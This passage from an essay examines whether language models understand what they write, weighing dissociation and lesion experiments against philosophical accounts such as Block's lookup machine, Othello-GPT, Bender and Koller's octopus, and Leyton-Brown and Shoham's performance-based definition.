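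Practice at solving may have done little for the smallest model's judging because it barely improved the model's solving. Scored on the most common answer from repeated attempts, the model rose only from 52.2 to 54.2 per cent on one set of problems. Its judging score before training was also below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so practice at judging may have helped partly by correcting a bias towards one verdict or teaching the model the answer format.

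The second half of the conclusion is better supported. On the same set of problems, the small model that had practised judging scored 55.2 per cent, three points above the untrained model. Its solutions were also shorter, and the 7B model's solutions were about a quarter as long after practice at judging as after practice at solving. But the models could write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a good way to check a solution is to solve the problem again, so practice at judging may have included a lot of practice at solving.

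These results do not amount to a double dissociation. The two 7B copies' scores do cross, since each beats the other at the task it practised, but the differences are only 0.5 and 0.7 points. In the smaller models, the copy that practised judging did better at both tasks. The results suggest that solving and judging draw on many of the same abilities, at least in mathematics.

Stories would be a better test of generation and comprehension, because writing a story doesn't involve answering a question about it. The experimenter should train both copies on the same stories, so that they differ only in what they practise. Both copies should also answer questions about unrelated subjects, to measure how much of any gain comes from learning the answer format. If the copy that practised writing got worse at answering questions, Zheng and colleagues' retraining method could show whether it had lost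 the ability or only stopped using it.

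## What separable abilities would say about understanding

Suppose the experiment with stories produced a double dissociation, and lesions confirmed that writing stories and answering questions about them have separate components. It would be tempting to conclude that the model doesn't understand what it writes. But whether two abilities have separate components and whether a system understands anything are different questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

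| | Understands what it writes | Doesn't understand what it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Partly separate components | A healthy person | A machine with one database of stories and another of answers |
| One shared mechanism | An imaginary person who uses the same brain tissue for both | A machine with a single database |

Brain damage can take away a person's ability to read and leave their ability to write, so people's abilities are partly separable. Healthy people still understand what they write, and if neurologists found more such divisions, nobody would conclude that we had been writing without understanding. If we imagine a person whose abilities can't be separated in this way, that seems no reason to doubt their understanding either.

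*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block's machine searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for the user's words and outputs the stored reply. It could write a story and answer every question about it. Suppose the database is compressed so that every stored number helps to encode both stories and answers. Damage to the database would then impair both abilities. Moving the stories to a second database would give the machine separate components, but it wouldn't change how much the machine understands.

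Real language models aren't machines of this kind, since they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. But Block's machine is still a counterexample to inferring understanding from shared components, just as the healthy person is a counterexample to inferring a lack of understanding from separate ones.

### What else the argument needs

Separate components would be evidence against understanding if three more things were true:

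- The undamaged model doesn't use its comprehension components when it writes. An experimenter could test this by disabling them and checking whether new stories stay coherent, and whether other parts have taken over.
- Those components do the work that understanding requires. Parts that only handle lettered options wouldn't count.
- The writing components don't provide any understanding themselves.

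*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model that makes the third premise doubtful. Researchers trained it to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still produced legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training data.

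The researchers could read the state of every square from the model's activations almost perfectly. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so it would fail any test made up of questions about the position. But it chooses its moves by tracking the board. If that counts as understanding the position, a system can generate with understanding and still fail every comprehension test. GPT-4 might similarly have tracked the sketches while writing the house story, then failed to use that information when answering the question.

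### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz think that Othello-GPT's board tracking does count. On their view, to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three grades of understanding by the mechanism that makes the connections:

- Conceptual understanding. The model has a feature, usually a direction in its activations, that connects different descriptions of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
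- State-of-the-world understanding. The model connects features into facts, and may update them as a situation changes. Othello-GPT is their main example of updating.
- Principled understanding. The model replaces memorised cases with a rule. One small network learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples it got nearly all the new ones right, using a circuit that treats numbers as rotations around a circle.

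On this view, a dissociation between generation and comprehension would matter for what it revealed about the model's mechanisms. If a model assembled its stories from memorised phrases but answered questions about them using features that tracked the events, it would understand the stories when answering but not when writing.

Beckmann and Queloz also give a reason to expect the two abilities to share a lot. Training rewards a model only for its predictions, so it learns to tell two inputs apart only if this helps it choose between outputs. The bridge feature both responds to the bridge in the input and makes the model write about it. This makes a complete split less likely, though it doesn't rule out separate components.

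Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge, an internal structure that explains what a system does. Suppose a lesion stopped a model from writing that Paris is the capital of France but not from accepting it as true. This would suggest that the model had stored the fact twice, not that it didn't know it.

A sceptic can reply that a pattern researchers find in a system may not represent anything. A classifier could detect jet streams in the workings of a climate model, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT's internal board is different because simple linear classifiers can read it, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and changing it changes the model's moves.

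The second point is the weakest, since they acknowledge that a control with random data also produced a faint board-like layout. The third is the strongest, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model would change its forecasts too. The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses the information. Calling this understanding requires accepting the theory that understanding is grasping connections, and that using them in this way counts as grasping them.

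Even if a model's abilities were separable, test scores would be a poor guide to how much it understands. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run in parallel. For example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it.

### Shallow and deep understanding

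Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, instead treat the distinction between shallow and deep understanding as the important one. They propose that the brain's core language system gives people only a shallow understanding. It recognises words and works out how they fit together, using what a person has learned about how people talk. Deep understanding requires the language system to pass information to other systems, which build models of minds, objects and places.

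The core system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about someone walking her dog, so it doesn't seem to check sentences against knowledge of the world. The best evidence that information moves on to other systems is that a region on the right side of the brain, which responds to thoughts about other people's beliefs, becomes active when people read about a character's beliefs, even if they don't have to answer a question.

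Casto and colleagues add that, when people speak, the core language system must receive information from the systems that work out what to say, so both generation and comprehension can be shallow or deep. The woman who finished other people's phrases fits this account. If Geschwind was right that damage had disconnected her speech areas from the rest of her brain, she lost both deep comprehension and deep generation.

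A dissociation between writing and answering wouldn't by itself show whether either ability depends on deep understanding. A more useful lesion would disable the parts of a model that track where things are or what characters believe. If the model's stories stayed grammatical but began to contradict themselves, and its answers also got worse, both abilities probably depended on the same deep understanding. If only the answers got worse, the stories may have been shallow from the start.

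The proposal is currently hard to refute. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence covers very few brain systems, that some studies find no sign of information being passed on, and that researchers have no agreed test of how deeply someone has understood a text. Without such a test, a defender could dismiss any counterexample as shallow understanding. Casto and colleagues respond by proposing standards for the brain evidence. Researchers should choose a region with a specific known function, locate it separately in each person, and show that it responds to language above its resting level. Meeting these standards would establish that the region was active, but not that the person understood, because the region could also be active when someone tries and fails to picture a confusing description.

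It is also unclear how far the proposal applies to current models. Casto and colleagues compare the core language system to early models such as GPT-2, but they note that larger models trained only on text can develop specialised parts for other kinds of thinking. Lacking built-in modules for reasoning about minds or objects therefore doesn't rule out deep understanding.

### Whether form can yield meaning

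If Bender and Koller (2020) are right in *Climbing towards NLU*, no dissociation result can show that a model trained only to predict text understands it. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. People usually communicate about things outside language, such as a window they want someone to open. A model that sees only text gets many examples of e and none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

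They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on different islands. The octopus becomes very good at predicting the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk, and can even praise a design for a coconut catapult without being found out. But when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words to things.

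On this view the octopus understands nothing, whether or not separate components handle its writing and answering. A perfect comprehension score wouldn't change that, because the answers would just be more text. A dissociation could explain some of the octopus's mistakes, but Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on one.

Bender and Koller's prediction about the bear no longer holds. When they put the question to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible practical advice. They could reply that developers now also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, so these models no longer learn from form alone. That would preserve the argument, but it would then not directly apply to most of the models people use.

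Millière and Buckner survey two ways of rejecting the argument itself. The first relies on the theory that a name refers to something because of a chain of use that goes back to whoever first named it. A model trained on human text might inherit these chains. Critics object that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do, and it isn't clear that models have intentions. Some philosophers answer that mechanical repetition is enough. But even if repetition gives a model's words meaning, it doesn't show that the model understands them, because people can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

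The second response is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has an obvious object to point to, and text contains much evidence of how people use them. A dissociation would matter more on this view, because a concept's role includes what follows from it as well as when to use it. A model that wrote "bachelor" in all the right places but could never work out that a bachelor is unmarried would have only part of the concept. It is still unclear whether learning which words follow which gives a model these roles or only an imitation of them.

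### Reliable answers as understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by performance. They represent a subject by a set of questions and score each answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score is high enough, say 0.7, and it almost never gives a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0, say no more than 1 time in 1,000.

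This definition requires a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that ridiculous answers are rarer than 1 in 1,000, an experimenter would need to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One bad answer about sketches is therefore far too little evidence that GPT-4 lacks understanding, and a test of 15 short questions is much too small to establish that a model understands.

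On this view, separate components do not matter, but a gap between scores may. Suppose half the items ask a model to write stories, on which it averages 0.9, and half ask questions about them, on which it averages 0.6. Its overall average of 0.75 passes, because the good stories make up for the mediocre answers. They cannot make up for ridiculous answers. If 1 in 20 of its answers to the questions is ridiculous, the overall rate is 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the limit.

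The obvious objection is that Block's machine would pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham must accept that it understands, because they follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce in holding that a difference without practical consequences is no difference at all. I think this is reasonable for a machine that actually stores every possible reply, but nobody can build one. In real systems, the internal mechanism affects how well they will handle questions nobody has tested. The network that learned modular addition got its training examples right both when it had memorised them and when it had found the rule, but only the rule worked on new sums. Random tests would have exposed this difference too, so looking inside helps most when future questions won't resemble any the experimenter can sample.

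Leyton-Brown and Shoham also suggest that a good explanation can replace many test questions, since someone who can explain an answer can usually answer similar questions. Potemkin understanding, where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, makes this shortcut risky when testing models.

### Whether human categories fit models

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) suggest that AI researchers may have created new modes of understanding. People build compact models of causes from little data, while language models learn enormous numbers of statistical correlations, and each approach may suit different problems. They also give an example of a misleading test, in which the model BERT scored close to humans at judging which statement fitted an argument. Its score fell to chance when researchers removed clues such as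 the word "not".

If a model showed a dissociation that is rare in people, Mitchell and Krakauer could take it as evidence that the model understands differently from us. But this reasoning could excuse any failure. If a model couldn't answer questions about its own story, for example, someone could say it has a mode of understanding that doesn't include answering questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of understanding that would prevent this.

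A proposed mode of understanding has to make predictions. If a model tracks events while writing a story but can't report them afterwards, its stories should rarely contradict themselves, it should keep answering questions about the events wrongly when the question format changes, and lesioning the tracking mechanism should make the stories worse. If these predictions fail, the model doesn't have that mode of understanding.

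A more radical objection is that generation and comprehension are human categories that may not fit models. People use different organs to listen and speak, but a language model processes the words it has written in the same way as the words it receives. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that tests centred on people risk missing strengths and weaknesses peculiar to models. An experimenter who looks only for a division between generation and comprehension could miss a more important division between a model's abilities.

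Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting the search with human abilities and revising those categories as researchers learn more about the mechanisms. This could produce categories that explain models well and have no human counterpart. Dissociation methods suit this approach because an experimenter can disable parts of a model without first deciding what they do, then see which scores drop together.

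Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that comes close to this. Merullo and colleagues estimated how much small changes to different parts of a model's weights would increase its average error across many inputs. A part has more effect on this average if the model uses it for many inputs. Removing the parts with little effect suppressed verbatim recitation and answering questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a text supplied in the prompt.

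Two kinds of question-answering were therefore separable, and one of them declined along with recitation, which is a form of generation. This looks more like a division between memorised material and reusable skills than one between generation and comprehension. Merullo and colleagues didn't select the weights by their effects on these tasks, so the pattern is harder to dismiss as a product of human categories, although people still chose which tasks to score.

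A lesion that impairs recitation but spares reasoning shows only a single dissociation, and recitation may be easier to disrupt, since one wrong word spoils it. A second lesion that impaired reasoning but spared recitation would make the new categories more convincing, especially if they also predicted which scores would fall on tasks that weren't used to identify them.
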